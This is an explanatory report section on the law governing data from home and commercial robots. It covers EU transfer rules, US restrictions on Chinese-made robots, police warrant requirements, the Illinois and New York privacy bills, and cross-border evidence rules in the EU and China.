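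The GDPR's transfer rules have a gap for private homes. According to the European Data Protection Board, a transfer takes place when one controller or processor passes data to another. A warehouse that lets its robots send video to China therefore has duties as the sender. The household exemption means a private owner usually doesn't count as a sender, so video that a home robot sends straight to its maker abroad may not count as a "transfer". The rest of the GDPR still applies to the maker, but a European authority may find it hard to enforce an order in China.

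European concern about foreign governments also extends to the United States. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending data there because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Its 2023 replacement lets American companies receive European data if they join a certification scheme. In China, a robot maker generally needs separate consent to send people's data abroad, and large transfers can require a government security review.

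### American limits on Chinese robots

The United States has gone further than the EU in restricting robots by country of origin. Its main measures restrict different things, and one is still a bill.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FCC's Covered List | New models of mobile robots that count as foreign-produced | In force since 28 July 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other designated adversaries | A bill, with a House hearing in July |
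| Justice Department's bulk-data rule | Giving large amounts of sensitive American data to China and five other countries | In force since April 2025 |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves equipment that uses radio frequencies, including almost anything with Wi-Fi, but it cannot approve new models of equipment on its Covered List. In the notice that added robots to the list, the FCC (2026) quotes a group of government agencies that warned that hostile actors could use robots "to surveil Americans" or could take control of the machines remotely. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the listing is broad enough to include robot vacuums and lawn mowers.

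People can keep using robots they already own, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC approved earlier, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Unitree said in July that its main products remained authorised but that its future models might not reach the American market (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). An American laboratory can therefore keep a G1 that already sends status reports to China, and can buy another.

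The test for "foreign-produced" concerns the hardware. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot stays off the list if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A robot assembled in California from $10,000 worth of components, $6,000 of them American, counts as foreign-produced. If the maker replaces $600 of foreign motors with American ones at the same price, the robot passes, although its cameras, software and servers are unchanged.

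Makers can ask the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. They must give details of their supply chains and commit to moving production to the United States, so the listing serves industrial policy as well as security. In October, the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to a previously approved robot, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. The waiver went to Intel for its factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

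Restricting an old model can make it less secure if its maker can no longer repair the software. Sidley notes that without a separate FCC waiver, makers could not have sent even security patches to previously approved foreign robots. That waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029. If the FCC lets it expire, American families could be left with robots whose known flaws no one is allowed to fix.

The GUARD Act targets China more directly. A Democrat and two Republicans introduced it in the House of Representatives on 3 June 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Security agencies would review humanoid and four-legged robots made in China and other designated adversaries, and any product they had not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears*, 2026). The bill has not become law, but the FCC's listing has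 since done much of what it proposed, without new legislation and for robots from every country. A House version of the annual defence bill also targets humanoids from foreign adversaries, according to the title of an August update by the law firm Cleary (2026).

One of the sponsors, John Moolenaar, said that Chinese robots "contain backdoors that can be hijacked for espionage". This claim has some basis, as Makris and Finisterre reported an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's older Go1 robot dog in March 2025. At a hearing in July, Michael Robbins, who leads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, testified that connected robots were sending data straight back to China and were "mapping, surveilling, and collecting audio" (IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026)). His testimony went beyond the public evidence. The G1 study supports the claim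 about sending data to China for status reports, but it did not confirm that recorded sound left the robot.

The Justice Department's rule is more relevant to recordings because it restricts the movement of data. It bars American companies from selling or licensing bulk sensitive data to companies tied to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. It also restricts contracts with suppliers and staff in those countries unless the American company meets government security requirements. "Bulk" means, for example, biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 Americans or precise locations from more than 1,000 devices. Encrypted or pseudonymised data still count.

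An American maker with 1,500 robots could therefore break the rule by sending their location histories to a Chinese labelling company without the required safeguards. But the ban on data sales does not cover data that the recipient collected directly from the people concerned. If an American buys a robot from a Chinese company and the robot sends recordings straight to that company, the rule probably does not apply.

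### Whether the maker's country is the right test

Rules based on a robot maker's country have a reasonable purpose. Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company in Hangzhou cannot easily refuse. American regulators made Ring delete videos and algorithms, but they would struggle to make a company with no American assets do the same. Robbins also argued that a compromised robot can "move, surveil, and act physically", which a stolen laptop cannot. That danger exists even if the robot keeps no recordings.

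However, several of the known privacy failures, including those at Ring and iRobot, involved American companies. The Romo's maker was Chinese, but the public account describes a careless error that any company could make, not a government operation. The FCC listing would have kept a new foreign vacuum off the American market but allowed an American one with the same fault.

The listing does not give the owner of an American-made robot the right to refuse the use of their data for training, delete a recording or demand better security, and the GUARD Act would not either. The bulk-data rule does stop a domestic maker from selling large collections of sensitive data to China, but not from selling them to an American advertiser.

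Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the FCC's restriction formally applies to all countries but is widely understood to target China. The same ban covers robots from Germany and Japan, which are American allies. A security standard like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act protects against careless makers in any country, but it would not by itself stop a foreign government from ordering a maker that meets the standard to hand over data. The United States could both limit data transfers to hostile governments and set minimum security requirements for every robot on sale.

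### When American police need a warrant

American police normally need a warrant or a resident's consent to take a robot from someone's home, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Recordings on the maker's servers have weaker protection. Hawkins explains in *Illinois Law Protects Personal Data* that states long relied on two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, *United States v. Miller* on bank records and *Smith v. Maryland* on telephone records. Under those decisions, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company.

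In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for a week or more of location records from a mobile phone, because the records were highly revealing and people could hardly avoid creating them. Video from a home robot can reveal even more, but people don't need a robot the way most need a phone. It is unclear which difference a court would consider more important.

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, also protects recordings stored in the cloud. Companies usually require a warrant before they give police the contents of a customer's cloud storage. But the law protects those contents most clearly when the company holds them only to provide storage or processing for the customer. A robot maker that is also allowed to train its own models on the recordings might not meet that condition. An owner who agrees to training could therefore unknowingly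 make it easier for police to obtain the video.

The law also lets companies disclose recordings if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In July 2022, Amazon told a senator that Ring had given videos to police in such emergencies 11 times that year without the owner's consent. A robot's recording of an assault could help save someone's life, but under this exception the company, not a judge, decides whether the danger is serious enough.

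Police have already used video from robots in public places. In 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that Serve Robotics had given Los Angeles police footage from a delivery robot that two people had tried to steal. The footage helped convict them. Few people would object to a company reporting an attack on its own property, but a police request for everything a home robot recorded during a dinner party would be much more intrusive.

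### The Illinois law and two bills

According to the ACLU of Illinois, the state became the first to limit police access to data from smart-home devices when its governor signed the Protecting Household Privacy Act. The civil liberties group calls the limits "modest". The state's constitution added little to the Fourth Amendment. Accurso notes in *Illinois Limits Police Access to Data Stored by Third Parties* that Illinois courts largely interpret the two in the same way.

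| | What police need | Main exceptions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's Protecting Household Privacy Act | A warrant | Emergencies, or consent from the owner or whoever has the device | In force since January 2022 |
| Illinois SB 3278 | A warrant | The same, but a company seeking consent must ask in writing about one crime | A bill, in a Senate committee when last reported |
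| New York S 9267 | A warrant | The owner's informed consent to a specific request | A bill that has passed only the Senate |

Under the Illinois act, police may not obtain household electronic data from a private company unless an exception applies (Illinois General Assembly). The emergency exceptions are narrow, and police who use one must apply for a warrant within 72 hours. A home robot, unlike one in a warehouse, fits the definition of a household device because it is primarily for use in a household and can communicate electronically.

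The act defines data less helpfully, as "any information or input provided by a person to a household electronic device". A spoken order to fold the washing is clearly input. But a guest whom the robot films from across the room has arguably provided nothing, so a court could decide that the act does not cover the video of her. Even if the act does cover it, the owner can consent to its disclosure without asking her. The act binds only state and local agencies, not the FBI or federal immigration officers.

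SB 3278 would extend the act expressly to home security and surveillance systems. A company that asks an owner for recordings on behalf of police would have to name the investigator and describe the crime, the period and the area covered. The bill also states that nothing in the act permits police to disclose household data for federal immigration purposes (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3278* (2026)). These changes would help owners make an informed choice but leave the definition of data unchanged. The General Assembly's record shows that the bill was still with the Senate's committee on AI and social media in April, and it does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse in January 2027, when a new legislature takes office.

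New York's bill, S 9267, is mainly about doorbell cameras, but it covers any internet-connected device sold to consumers that captures images of people or property. It would limit police access to footage from a "coordinated surveillance feature", meaning a function that gives someone other than the owner access to video (New York State Senate's *Consumer Camera Privacy Act* (2026)). Read literally, this definition includes remote operation and perhaps every upload to the maker. The bill would also require separate consent before a company could train algorithms on the footage. People could sue for at least $500 per violation.

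The bill has two weaknesses when applied to robots. It has no exception for emergencies, so police looking for a kidnapped child would need a warrant or the owner's consent. It also gives the device's owner the right to consent to disclosure. If a family rents a robot that its maker still legally owns, the maker could arguably consent to disclosing video from the family's living room. Legislators could fix the second weakness by giving the right to whoever lives with the robot.

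The Senate passed S 9267 on 2 June and sent it to the Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *S 9267* (2026). An identical bill, the New York State Assembly's *Consumer Camera Privacy Act* (2026), had gone to a committee in March. Unless the Assembly acts before the end of December, supporters will have to start again next year. A separate proposal, the New York State Legislature's *Smart Surveillance Device Privacy Act*, deals with emergencies better than S 9267 does. It would allow emergency access with later review by a judge, and it would cancel contract terms that give police access without a warrant.

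### Police access in Europe and China

In the EU, national criminal procedure law sets the conditions under which police can obtain a recording, within the limits of EU law. In *Landeck* (2024), a case about a mobile phone, the Court of Justice held that police generally need approval from a court or independent authority before they search the phone's data, except in urgent cases. The same reasoning would fit a robot that holds months of household video. Police must also tell the person about the search once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

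Since 18 August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let authorities in one member state order certain online companies in another to produce data, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. An order for the contents of recordings needs a judge's approval and generally must concern a serious crime. The rules cover a robot maker if storing users' data is a defining part of its service, which is more likely for a cloud video library than for a brief upload to fix a fault. In the UK, police usually need a judge's order to obtain confidential records from a company.

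An American warrant can also conflict with European law when a maker has European customers. Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, American authorities can require communications and cloud companies under their jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Storing a Munich family's video in Munich would therefore not necessarily prevent an American court from obtaining it. Under the GDPR, however, such an order is not enough to justify the transfer, which needs a separate basis, such as an international agreement.

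Chinese companies must cooperate when police or security agencies request data for criminal investigations or national security. They may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without government approval. A German detective investigating a burglary might therefore be unable to get a recording held by a robot's Chinese maker, even with the owner's consent, unless the owner has kept a copy.
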